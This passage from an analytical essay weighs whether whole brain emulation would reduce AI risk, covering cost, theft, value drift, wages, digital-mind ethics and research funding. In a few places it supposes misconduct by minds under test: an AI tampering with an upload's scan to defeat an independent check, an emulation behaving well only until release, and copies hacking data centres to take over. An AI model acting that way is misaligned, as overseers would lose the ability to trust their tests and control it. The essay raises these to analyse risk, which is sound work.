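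Current chips are nowhere near these speeds. If uploads can run at only about five times natural speed, as the 2026 essay estimates, they would experience two and a half years in six months and 20 years in four years. Making copies helps only a little. A million leading AI chips could run about 50 uploads at once, which would do 125 person-years of work in six months, as much as 250 living researchers. At $40,000 an hour each, the uploads would cost almost $9 billion, while the researchers would cost about $50 million at the essay's rate of $200 an hour. By the essay's figures, the same chips could instead run 62,500 to 125,000 copies of a leading AI model.

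One reply is that $9 billion is a small price for preventing a catastrophe, and that no company can hire 50 copies of the best researcher alive. This argument holds only for tasks that AI can't do or that people can't trust it to do, such as checking whether an AI's own safety research is honest. The Foresight Institute's report on its 2023 workshop suggests that emulation research could help people oversee AI and improve the human feedback used to train it. But the essay predicts that living people with AI tools will be available for oversight at far lower cost. Better computers would make both uploads and AI cheaper.

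Fast uploads would also help people who build dangerous AI. Bostrom describes an imaginary "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything equally. AGI would arrive sooner, but safety research would have made as much progress by then as it would have without the accelerator, so only the date would change. Fast uploads reduce the risk only if they speed up safety research more than AI development.

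Earlier uploads might lower the risk from AI if safety research consists mainly of thinking. Computers would not speed up with the uploads, so a three-month experiment would feel like 15 months to an upload running at five times natural speed. Developing AI requires many large experiments, and uploads would have to wait for them. Salamon and Shulman considered the computers' relative slowness an advantage, because uploads could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were testing. Bostrom expected trial and error to play only a small part in learning to control superintelligent AI. But much of today's safety research consists of experiments on existing models, so it would also have to wait for computers.

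Long periods of fast work might also change the uploads. At 1,000 times natural speed, an hour-long meeting with ordinary humans would last almost six weeks for an upload, so uploads could talk easily only with one another. Fifty thousand years is about ten times as long as recorded history, and nobody knows what such isolation would do to a mind.

Shulman's remedy is to delete each copy after a short time, with its consent, and start again from a saved state that has passed tests. This should prevent gradual changes in values, whether or not it is ethical. But researchers have to learn, and a copy that restarted every week would have to rely on notes from earlier copies. If its owners instead saved it after it had learned something, they would also save any change in its values.

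Someone might also steal a copy of an upload and make it work on the kind of AI that the original person wanted to prevent. Honest owners could test an upload thoroughly by restarting it from a saved state, but a thief could use the same method to try one threat or lie after another until the upload cooperated. Shulman expected the incentive to pirate emulations to be greater than for any software today, because emulations could replace so much paid labour.

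The size of an upload offers some protection against theft. If it fills 2.7 million gigabytes, copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 25 days, and the thief would need thousands of chips to run it. A rival government could manage that more easily than a criminal gang.

### Enhancing an upload step by step

An upload might become far more intelligent than any human and still keep its values if its makers changed it gradually and tested it after each change. Shulman describes how they could give thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education or altered brain software, keep the best performers, and delete the rest. He expects most changes that mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic differences to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill.

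It is easier to test whether a copy has become better at mathematics than whether it has become slightly less honest. If each upgrade had a 2% chance of damaging the upload's values without anyone noticing, the chance of at least one such failure in 30 upgrades would be

1 − 0.98^30 = 0.45

or 45%. Testing could reduce this risk, but Salamon and Shulman themselves warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

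Competition would make the risk from modified emulations worse. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) reports a conversation in which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of several organisations that study existential risk, worried about very capable emulations that were not quite human. He asked what would happen if giving up part of their humanity gave them an advantage. Shulman was similarly concerned that if a risky change made emulations more productive, competitors might have to adopt it or go out of business.

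An upload may not be a better starting point than an AI. Bostrom notes that people have long experience of human intelligence but none of how a human mind would respond to major upgrades. He thought careful programmers might be able to design an AI whose behaviour was easier to predict. That possibility is less reassuring now, because the leading AI models learn most of their abilities in training and their developers only partly understand how they work. The 2026 essay still predicts that changes to an upload would be harder to interpret than changes to an AI, because people choose an AI's architecture but not the brain's.

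For uploads to lower the risk, developers would also have to stop improving ordinary AI while the slower and more expensive uploads caught up. According to the essay, this is unlikely without a global moratorium. Tallinn said that using uploads to keep up with AI would be like helping horses compete with cars.

### Whether long-lived minds would be more careful

Bostrom argues that people in general have a selfish reason to want advanced technology quickly, because almost everyone alive today will be dead within a century. Someone aged 70 might prefer a risky AI in ten years, which could cure ageing, to a safe one in 50. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to part of his book, adds that people with this motive should become more cautious once they have a reasonable chance of living very long lives anyway. An upload would not age, so it could wait for the safer AI. Salamon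 and Shulman also thought that uploads, having already lived through a radical technological change, might treat further risks more seriously.

However, uploads might fear death less if they could make copies of themselves. Shulman imagines two hostile countries, either of which could destroy the other by attacking first but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. Ordinary people would consider that loss a disaster, but a population of copies that regarded one another as replaceable might not mind, because it could restore its numbers as soon as it had built new computers. Such a population would still want to avoid an AI that could destroy every copy, but it might be reckless about other dangers.

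The first uploads may not be especially cautious people, either. Scanning destroys the brain, so living volunteers, if the law allowed them, would have to accept death for an unproven technology. Even careful uploads might hurry if they thought a rival was close to building AGI. This is the weakest of the four arguments because so little is known about how uploads would think.

### Two dangerous transitions

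Bostrom expects mature AI to be more powerful than uploads, so a world that developed uploads first would still have to deal with AI later. If AI came first and went well, it would make uploads obsolete for most purposes, and the world might face only one dangerous transition instead of two.

Let r(E) be the chance that the arrival of emulations causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Let r(A after E) be the chance that AI causes one later, if the world has survived the arrival of emulations. The total risk is then

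r(E) + (1 − r(E)) × r(A after E)

which has to be lower than r(A), the risk if AI comes first, for uploads to make the world safer. With invented values of 5% for r(E), 10% for r(A after E) and 20% for r(A), the total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145

so the risk is 14.5% if uploads come first and 20% if AI does. The two orders would be equally dangerous if r(A after E) were

(0.20 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95 = 0.158

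or about 15.8%. In this example, uploads therefore have to reduce the later risk from AI by more than a fifth just to make up for their own dangers.

| r(E) | r(A after E) | r(A) | Total risk if uploads come first | Safer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 20% | 14.5% | Uploads first |
| 5% | 18% | 20% | 22.1% | AI first |
| 15% | 10% | 20% | 23.5% | AI first |
| 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 7.4% | AI first |
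| 15% | 30% | 60% | 40.5% | Uploads first |

Uploads halve the risk from AI in every row except the second. Halving a 20% risk from AI justifies taking on a 5% risk from emulation, but halving a 5% risk from AI does not. Bostrom therefore concludes that the route through emulation should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage AI.

Bostrom thought that AI would probably be less dangerous in a world with uploads. Fast and numerous emulations would be closer to AI in ability than ordinary people are, so they might be better able to control it. They might also be smarter than the average person if their makers chose the most capable people to scan. Both benefits are smaller if an upload needs tens of thousands of chips and runs at only a few times natural speed.

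The formula also leaves out time. If society used uploads to postpone AI for 20 years, and other dangers such as nuclear war carried a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe per year, the wait would add almost two percentage points to the risk. In the first row of the table, the risk with uploads would still be lower, at about 16%.

### Conflict, computer security and open development

The danger from emulations themselves depends partly on what happens before they arrive. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that developing emulation sooner would be broadly safer, because computers would be slower and the effects of emulation therefore more gradual.

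Bostrom was less sure that emulation would bring a slower transition than AI. *Superintelligence 27* also questions this, because progress in emulation might be unusually abrupt. A brain model that lacks one essential mechanism may be useless until someone discovers that mechanism, and then suddenly work.

With less confidence, Eckersley and Sandberg suggested that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. There would then be more emulations at the start, which would presumably make it harder for copies of one person to dominate, although this depends on who pays for the scans and who controls the computers.

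In their analysis, the risk of conflict depends largely on computer security. If people can effectively enforce their ownership of computing power, emulation looks comparatively safe. If computing power is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries. For example, a group of uploads could multiply by breaking into other people's data centres, and a government that feared this might attack first. Salamon and Shulman also mentioned hacking as one way a clan of copies could take over.

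Security also affects whether researchers should share their work. Eckersley and Sandberg thought that open development would make emulation safer if people could secure the computers that run it, but might make it more dangerous if those computers were deeply and unavoidably insecure. They pointed to some arguments that security is achievable, and tentatively concluded that working towards emulation with open scientific methods and open-source software would be good policy.

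The advice to develop the software openly conflicts with one of the main arguments for uploads. If everyone has the same software, no careful project gets a lead of six months or four years. Open development makes it less likely that one group will seize power, but it also gives up the lead that Bostrom's patient researchers were supposed to use. For anyone who favours uploads for safety, which of these matters more depends on how far they trust the project most likely to lead.

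Uploads could also help prevent conflict. Shulman proposed that rival countries enforce treaties through joint inspection teams of copies that each side trusted. The teams could look for banned weapons or AI projects and then return to an earlier saved state, so they couldn't pass on what they had seen. This might make a ban on dangerous AI easier to enforce, but it too would require computers that neither side could tamper with.

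### What an earlier upload date means for AI safety work

How an earlier forecast for uploads affects AI risk priorities depends on why the forecast changed. If people come to expect uploads in 2045 instead of 2070 because they think AGI will arrive sooner and do the research, AI safety has become more urgent. If the reason is a breakthrough in scanning or neuroscience, the effect depends on when AGI is expected.

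If uploads arrive well before AGI, AI safety would involve a different kind of work. Some research on AI could wait for uploads to do it, but people would need to find ways to check that uploads were accurate, protect them from theft, and decide who could copy them. They would also want safety researchers to have uploads at least as soon as AI developers did. Bostrom expects plenty of warning before emulation arrives, so much of this preparation could wait until a mouse had been convincingly emulated.

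The extra time might also be shorter than it looks. If uploads arrived 12 years before AGI would otherwise have come, and then doubled the speed of AI research, AGI would arrive after only six years. Ordinary AI safety research would become less urgent only if uploads sped it up more than they sped up AI research.

If uploads arrive soon after AGI, AI safety is at least as urgent as before. AGI would probably do most of the work of creating the uploads, so people would first need AGI they could trust. A deceptive AI could tamper with the scan or the brain model, making the upload useless as an independent check on that AI. Salamon and Shulman raised the possibility of using partly controlled AGI to create emulations, which could then help build more advanced AGI. For that plan to work, researchers need to know how to control early AGI and how to test an emulation without relying on the AI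 that built it.

Uploads also can't prevent a catastrophe that happens before they exist. Suppose there is a 15% chance that AI causes one before the first upload arrives, and a 6% chance that it causes one later if it hasn't by then. The total risk is about 20%. If uploads halve the later risk and add none of their own, the total falls only to about 17.5%.

Earlier uploads could matter more if governments had paused AI development. The 2026 essay describes a global moratorium as the best case for emulation, but an unlikely one. If a moratorium began when AGI arrived and lasted three years, uploads that came two years after it began would have one year to help, while uploads that came after four years would be too late. Earlier uploads would therefore make work on a moratorium more valuable and slightly shorten the moratorium needed.

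If uploads arrive long after AGI, an earlier date makes almost no difference to the urgency of AI safety. If AGI arrived in 2033, moving the first upload from 2090 to 2060 would not change what people had to do before 2033. Uploads might help correct some mistakes in 2060, but AI systems would by then have been acting on those mistakes for 27 years.

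## What uploads would mean for other long-term concerns

Uploads could drive down wages, help a regime hold on to power, suffer in large numbers, or survive a plague that killed everyone else. AGI raises most of the same issues and will very probably raise them first. An earlier date for uploads therefore adds urgency mainly to questions specific to copied brains, such as whether anyone may switch off a damaged emulation or which of two copies owns the original's property.

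### Wages and growth

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that ordinary AI is less than halfway to human ability when cheap emulations arrive, so employers need emulations for almost everything. He explained to Gizmodo what would then happen to pay. If factories can quickly make plenty of suitable computers, the wage for each type of job falls to

wage = hardware + training ÷ number of copies + extra payoff

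The hardware cost covers renting and running the computer for one emulation. The extra payoff is the amount needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that training an emulation as a lawyer costs $1 million, each copy then works for 20,000 hours, hardware costs $5 an hour and the extra payoff is $3 an hour. With one copy, training adds $50 an hour and the wage is $58. With 10,000 copies, training adds half a cent and the wage is about $8. Human lawyers of equal skill would have to match that wage. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once emulations of 1,000 people compete for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds exist.

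Running an upload on today's chips would cost roughly $40,000 an hour, too much to compete with human lawyers. Hardware would have to become 8,000 times cheaper to bring that down to $5, which would take about 25 years if computing got ten times cheaper every 6.4 years. The first upload could therefore arrive decades before uploads affect wages, unless hardware is already cheap by then.

Hanson's claim about growth is more radical. Economists often describe an economy's output with a formula that Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* also uses:

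Y = A × L^a × K^b

In a Cobb-Douglas model of the economy, with exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital (such as machines and buildings) and technology held constant, doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%, because there are too few workers to use the new machines. Doubling both labour and capital doubles output. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson argues that the slow supply of skilled workers holds back growth today, but factories could make emulations as fast as they make machines. In his book *The Age of Em*, he assumes an economy that doubles every month, which would make it 4,096 times larger after a year.

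He has two arguments for that figure. Some 3D printers can print half their own parts in three days, so if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Economic growth also sped up enormously when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming, and another jump of that size would give a doubling time of a week to a month.

The economist Bryan Caplan calls these arguments "astoundingly weak" in Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. He argues that zoning, regulation and scarce resources would slow construction, and that people would have to do any essential job that emulations did badly. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have raised the same objections before the earlier jumps, and that a country that cleared the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Hanson's reply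 gives good reason to expect some obstacles to fall. But a printer is a poor guide to how fast emulations could multiply, because emulations run on advanced chips, which are made in factories that take years to build.

Hanson hopes that people could live on their investments, since they would own nearly everything when the emulation economy began. That wouldn't help people who have no investments. Caplan also doubts that the arrangement would last. Emulations might run so fast that many of their generations passed in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and 100 generations passed in a year, the chance of a seizure that year would be

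1 − 0.995^100 = 0.39

Caplan puts the chance at around 40%. If emulations ran at five times natural speed, which is closer to what current chips could manage, they would live through only a fifth of a 25-year generation each year, and the chance would be 0.1%. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantees.

AGI would put the same pressure on wages even without uploads. Epoch AI's essay gives a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. In the long run, its argument depends on fixed resources such as land. If doubling labour and capital then raises output by only about 87%, wages fall by about 7% with each doubling and halve after ten, unless technology improves fast enough to compensate. Earlier uploads would make the economic problem more urgent only if they arrived well before AGI, because few employers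 would want an upload once cheaper AI could do the work.

### Groups of loyal copies

Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could staff an army or police force, but it would also have an advantage in ordinary business. It could save a worker's state at its most productive moment, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to avoid deletion, so superorganisms could outbid them for computers in a market where wages barely cover the hardware.

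Some people might join willingly. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who expects to survive as a copy might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening.

Shulman thinks superorganisms would make it easier for one group, perhaps with terrible values, to take control of the world, but would also make it easier to prevent unlimited competition. Without such control, emulations might have to give up happiness and other things people value to stay productive. Competing colonists in space might use nearly all the resources they found to expand faster.

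80,000 Hours adds that emulations would not age, so their values could last for a very long time. Dictatorships often soften when the dictator dies, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin's death in 1953, but an uploaded dictator might never die.

Hanson disagrees with much of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias. Nations share values much less than teams and firms do, which suggests that loyalty becomes harder to maintain as groups grow. If all workers restart from one saved mind, it may be hard to combine what they learn in different jobs, so the group would innovate slowly. Property and contracts would also provide most of the benefits of cooperation more easily. Before being copied, an emulation could agree on what resources each copy would get and when that copy's life would end.

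This is a strong reply to the idea that superorganisms would take over the economy, but a weaker reply to concerns about a police state, because police don't need to innovate much to control people who have no weapons or computers of their own. Hanson himself expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among emulations.

Uploads might also preserve dissent and expertise. Exiles could keep an archived copy of a murdered journalist, or of the last engineers who knew how to run a power station, and restart them under a better government. But the exiles would have to keep the archive from the regime, because whoever ran the copies could use resets to interrogate or torture them, as *What are the ethical challenges related to whole brain emulation?* points out.

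*Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010) applied the same argument to any software that can replace human workers. A regime with AGI wouldn't need uploads to staff its police. Uploading would also make possible a ruler who never dies, but AGI might find a way to stop ageing before it produced an upload. Here too, earlier uploads matter mainly if they precede AGI.

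### Animal, damaged and deleted emulations

The first moral questions will probably concern animals. According to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*, Sandberg expects researchers to start with animals such as snails and fruit flies, then move to mice. If Schons's forecast for small brains is right, laboratories may need rules for emulated flies or zebrafish by about 2034.

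Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves the same cruel impulse. He told Gizmodo that it might be best to assume an emulation could have the same mental processes as the original, and suggested giving virtual mice virtual painkillers. Emulations could spare living animals, but a laboratory that now uses 100 mice could run an experiment on 100,000 emulated copies.

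Early human emulations may be damaged, because researchers will have to learn from their mistakes. Sandberg argues, in a passage quoted by BioEdge, that if it would be wrong to let a person in the same condition die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. Researchers could have many emulated patients who need expensive care and have no realistic chance of a cure. At $40,000 an hour each, ten of them would cost $3.5 billion a year.

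Pausing an emulation that needs treatment is a partial solution. While stored on a disk, it feels nothing and doesn't get worse, so unlike a human patient, it can wait for a cure. But someone would have to be responsible for restarting it, and a company that had gone bankrupt or lost interest might never do so.

Deletion would matter most if copies were widely used as workers. Hanson expects most emulations to exist only for a short task, and thinks they would see deletion as choosing not to remember part of their lives. The original could consent before being copied, but a copy that woke up with an hour to live might feel differently. Hanson suggests that copies could instead retire and run very slowly at little cost. On current chips this would save less than he hopes, because an emulation would fill the memory of thousands of chips however slowly it ran.

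In a post on Econlib (2016), Caplan argues that emulations might not have a choice, because people would at first control which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Employers could choose docile people, make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death to find out how hard they could work, and then demand as much from all later copies. Hanson replied that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical work and aren't what motivates the world's most productive people. He also thinks low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. These are reasons to expect less slavery for profit, but a cruel owner could still abuse an emulation.

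### What experts expect of digital minds

Caviola and Saad's survey in February and March 2025 had 67 respondents: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, seven forecasters, 20 philosophers and other academics, and four people who claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible and a 73% chance that someone will ever create one, with a 50% chance by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

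Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience, but unlikely to be the first such system. Some doubted they would come first because large brain projects have a disappointing record and machine learning receives far more investment. Some thought AI could speed up emulation, while others thought a catastrophe might prevent it.

*Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) provides little information about animals because its survey told participants to disregard minds with a much lower capacity for welfare than a typical human's. That probably excludes an emulated fly, and perhaps a mouse, even though researchers will almost certainly emulate both before a person.

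Participants also expected digital minds to multiply quickly. They had to assume that the first one was a machine learning system created by 2040. Their median estimate was that within five years of its creation, all digital minds together would have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people. This estimate doesn't apply to uploads, because a billion of them, at 20,000 chips each, would need 20 trillion of today's chips.

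If the participants are right, AI will probably make societies face the question of digital suffering even without uploads. If uploads came earlier, the question would be harder to ignore, because more people would find it plausible that a copied brain can suffer.

### Controlling a mind and treating it well

Much of what makes software safer would be wrong to do to a person. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates this with the hypothetical case of Emma, a generic emulation that a company builds in about 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her mind barely works, and her makers spend the equivalent of millions of years adjusting it by trial and error. When she becomes coherent, they test whether she is safe.

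If Emma knew she was in a test, she might behave well only until her release. The company therefore makes her believe she has escaped, and gives her what look like chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she makes the wrong choice, the company erases her memory, alters her mind slightly and tries again. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values change.

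Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which this plausibly wrongs her:

- creating her mainly for use
- destroying unsatisfactory versions
- making her suffer
- deceiving her
- brainwashing her
- watching her constantly
- making her work without pay or free consent
- confining her
- limiting her abilities
- denying her any political voice

They add that such an unusual mind might be open to harms that humans can't imagine.

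The company could reply that Emma's life is good overall and that without the tests she would never have existed. Bradley and Saad give three answers. First, companies may not pay for a good life, just as most buyers of meat don't pay for animals to have one. Second, a later benefit doesn't cancel a wrong, just as giving a colleague a pay rise doesn't make it acceptable to punch her. Third, the final version's pleasure doesn't benefit the versions the company deleted.

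The company might also argue that a less careful rival would otherwise create such minds first. That may be true, but it supports rules that bind every company better than it supports mistreating Emma. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay creating such minds until they have solved these problems, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

In the story, Emma goes through about 10 million years of testing in under two years. At five times natural speed, that would take more than a million copies running at once, on over 20 billion of today's chips. But most of the wrongs done to her would be just as real if a company did them to one emulation for a year.

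The argument also weakens the case for uploads as a safety measure, because Shulman's reasons for trusting uploads depend on the kind of repeated testing that Emma goes through. The tests would be easier to justify if the upload came from a volunteer who had agreed to them, since it would remember agreeing. Even so, a copy could change its mind halfway through.

Bradley and Saad apply the same ten challenges to advanced AI systems, so the conflict will arise even without uploads if AI systems have moral interests. Earlier uploads would make it more urgent, because their moral interests would be harder to deny than those of AI systems.

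### If emulations are not conscious

Some people think no emulation could have experiences, because consciousness depends on living tissue or on something else that computation doesn't provide. The philosopher John Searle popularized a comparison with computer models of rainstorms, which don't make anyone wet. A common reply is to imagine replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. The person would go on thinking and talking as before, and it seems implausible that their experiences would fade without their noticing.

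If the sceptics are right that emulations have no experiences, an emulated mouse feels no pain and deleting an emulated worker harms nobody. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that two beings can deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way, and a complete lack of experience would be a strong candidate for such a difference. Emulations would still affect wages and power, since Shulman's argument depends only on what they do.

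If emulations were not conscious, uploading would be far more dangerous for the people who chose it. They would die, and their copies would assure their families that the procedure had worked. This testimony would not show that the copies were conscious, because an accurate emulation of someone who believed they were conscious would claim to be conscious whether or not it was. If everyone eventually uploaded, civilisation might remain active but contain no conscious beings, and humanity would have gone extinct without anyone realising.

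Nobody knows how to rule out either view, so the sensible policy depends on how bad each mistake would be. If there were only a 10% chance that emulations can suffer, torturing a million of them would in expectation be as bad as torturing 100,000 people. Basic protection from cruelty is a small burden by comparison. Encouraging healthy people to upload, or giving each of a million copies a vote, would be much harder to justify. Earlier uploads would leave less time to find out which view is right.

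### Whether uploads would help humanity survive

Uploads can't catch a virus that infects cells, and Hanson notes that they need not depend on biological resources, so a collapse of farming wouldn't starve them. They could also keep backups, and Hanson thinks an emulation could save one at least every five minutes of its own time. If each backup filled 2.7 million gigabytes, a day's backups would need nearly 800 million gigabytes, but a monthly backup stored in several countries would be enough to survive most accidents.

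An upload would still need computers and electricity. Each H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them draw up to 14 megawatts, not counting cooling, compared with 20 watts for a brain. If a plague killed everyone who ran the power stations, the uploads would stop running soon afterwards.

| Danger | People | Uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Directly exposed | Immune, but still need power and repairs |
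| Collapse of farming | Starve | Don't need food, but may depend on people who do |
| Nuclear war | Directly exposed | Remote backups may survive without anything to run them |
| Malicious software | Affected through services they rely on | Could be altered, erased or held to ransom |
| Hostile AI | Exposed | Exposed, on computers the AI might seize |

Uploads would protect humanity from extinction by disease only once robots could run mines, power stations and chip factories without human help. Such robots would probably come from progress in AI. The computers running the uploads would also have to be secure. Eckersley and Sandberg argued that this security matters for conflict between countries as well. If most uploads ran on the same software, one flaw could endanger all of them.

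The benefit of an earlier date is small. If the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills everyone is 0.01%, having self-sufficient uploads in 2060 instead of 2090 would lower the total risk by about 0.3 percentage points. Copies of skilled biologists could also help someone design such a pathogen, although AI may offer that help sooner. And if emulations aren't conscious, their survival wouldn't preserve what most people want to save.

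### Questions that only uploads raise

Unlike AI systems, uploads would have widows, heirs and childhood memories. According to Cision's *Can software suffer?*, Sandberg's paper raises the problem of several copies running at once, including their legal status and what it means to end one while others continue. If two copies of a married homeowner woke up on the same day, current law wouldn't determine which of them owned the house or was still married. The heirs may also have already sold the house, because the original must have died before the scan.

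An upload's file would also contain the person's own secrets and any they knew about other people. Police might want to search it, and creditors might claim it as property.

If uploads come in 2045 instead of 2090, legislators have 45 fewer years to settle these matters. AGI could help to draft the laws, so most of that work can wait for clearer signs, such as a convincing mouse emulation. Consent needs attention now because companies and non-profits already preserve brains. A person who signs up today may want to wake up once, as a free individual, and may never have considered being copied 10,000 times, run as a damaged version or transferred to a new owner. Preservation organisations can ask clients about these possibilities while the clients are still alive.

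## Whether to fund emulation research to reduce AI risk

Preparing for uploads and hastening them are separate decisions. A law on what happens to a copied person's property would be useful whenever uploads arrive, and passing it would not bring them closer, whereas developing a faster microscope would. Some work does both. For example, a good test of whether a mouse emulation is accurate would help both regulators and the people trying to build one.

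An earlier forecast for emulation is a reason to prepare sooner, but it can also be a reason not to try to speed emulation up. If uploads look likely in 2040 because AGI will do most of the research, a laboratory that spends $100 million on that research today may only be doing work that AGI would soon do faster.

### A small field with little money

Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that the total exceeds 5,000 even when everyone in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software is included. They conclude that any new funder could have an "outsized impact".

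The web summary by Zanichelli and colleagues puts worldwide spending on basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years. Emulation gets only a small part of that, probably in the low tens of millions. The neuroscience figure is also uncertain. Schons's estimate of $8 billion in ten years comes to $0.8 billion a year, and a footnote in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* mentions $2 billion to $4 billion as a possible alternative, depending on what is counted.

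Neuromorphic AI, which only borrows ideas from the brain, attracts far more money than emulation research. In June 2026 the start-up Flourish raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Flourish wants to build AI that needs much less power than today's language models, and Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) describes its method as reverse-engineering real neurons. If emulation research gets $30 million a year, it would take about 17 years to spend $500 million.

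### The safety case for speeding it up

About 30 researchers met in Oxfordshire for the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop on whether emulation could arrive early enough to make AI safer. One participant, Andregg, now at Eon Systems, argued that the computing might be less of a challenge than people assume. The organisers hoped for "differential technology development", which means speeding up a safer technology relative to a dangerous one. They thought software based directly on human brains would be the safer one.

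The Foresight Institute listed three conditions for emulation research to reduce AI risk: AGI must not arrive very soon, a concerted effort must be able to greatly speed up the development of emulation, and that effort must not create other serious risks.

The condition about AGI now looks doubtful, since several forecasters expect AI to replace the human researchers at AI companies in 2027. One speaker, Lisa Thiergart, had already cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. No one has made the concerted effort either, and the workshop's grants were $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

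The organisers also admitted that learning how human cognition works might speed up AI. Thiergart suggested keeping technical insights confidential, but this is hard to combine with the collaboration across many disciplines that participants thought emulation needed.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers, is more cautious in a 2022 profile by Benjamin Hilton. It rates emulation as "sometimes recommended", a step below its top priorities. It is reasonably confident that research on governing emulation could be important, but unsure whether speeding up the technology would be good.

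Two of its reasons in favour are that people have long experience of understanding human minds, and that emulations of simple animals would give some warning before human ones. Its reasons against are that emulation is itself a powerful form of AI, so speeding it up brings such AI sooner, and that the brain data it needs might help people build neuromorphic AI, which Bostrom considered less safe than other kinds.

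80,000 Hours concludes that emulation research could be extremely valuable if other AI is very dangerous and the research also makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. Many people still believe that AI is very dangerous, but the claim about emulation coming first is much harder to defend than it was in 2022.

### How partial success could help build AI

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops the worry about neuromorphic AI into a full argument:

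1. A true human emulation would be very good for humanity, because it could help prevent a catastrophe from AGI.
2. Researchers will get there gradually, since some features of the brain are much easier to measure and model than others.
3. Long before they can emulate a person, they will therefore be able to reproduce some of what makes brains intelligent.
4. AI developers will take whatever works and use machine learning to fill in the rest.
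5. Faster progress towards AGI makes human extinction more likely.

On this view, a project does harm if it succeeds partially and good only if it succeeds completely, and partial success is much more likely. Even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, or the tools for making one, would count as partial success.

Gradual progress is a safe assumption, given how slowly neuroscientists have moved from worms to flies. It is less clear that AI developers would find the results useful. They have taken little from neuroscience in recent years, and The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) describes how the two fields have diverged. The essay's explanation is that neuroscience hasn't yet advanced far enough to offer much that AI developers can use. That may be true, but they would also have taken little if there were little left to learn from brains.

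The essay has a good reply to this. An upload can rescue humanity only if it can do something that AI can't, and someone must first have moved that ability from a brain into a computer, where AI developers could access it. But this assumes that uploads are useful for their abilities. If people wanted uploads because they trusted them, uploads could be useful even if AI were already better at everything. AI developers would then have nothing to learn from a partial emulation, so hastening emulation would do little harm. It might also do little good, because uploads would cost $40,000 an hour.

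The essay considers several ways around the problem and rejects them:

- **Secrecy.** A human emulation would take many years and a very large organisation, which makes leaks likely.
- **Copying without understanding.** Anyone who can copy a whole brain could have copied a piece of cortex earlier, and news that a method works tends to spread.
- **Leaving out learning.** A model of the brain's electrical activity alone would not reveal how neurons learn, but it might behave like a person for only a minute or so, and language models can already do about as much in that time.

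In the comments, one reader asked whether short-lived emulations could still help with AI safety if each could delegate parts of a problem to others and judge their work. The author doubted that copies that stay accurate for 30 minutes would be enough, found five to ten hours "plausible-ish", and guessed that a month would probably be enough. A copy that works for a month has to learn, so short-lived emulations don't easily avoid the need to emulate learning.

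Another reader thought the danger mattered little, because AI companies are making rapid progress without brain data and superintelligence will arrive anyway unless governments ban AI research. The author answered that a ban would be hardest to enforce against new ideas that need little computing, and that emulation research is a source of such ideas. This is a serious problem for the safety case, because a long pause in AI development would give uploads their best chance of arriving in time, but it is also when a leaked insight about the brain would do the most damage.

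The author is not a neuroscientist and describes these opinions as mostly recent. The essay also allows that a crash programme could make sense if a company such as Flourish had worked out the brain's main algorithms but not yet turned them into dangerous AI, because there would be less left to leak.

### Connectomes as a possible exception

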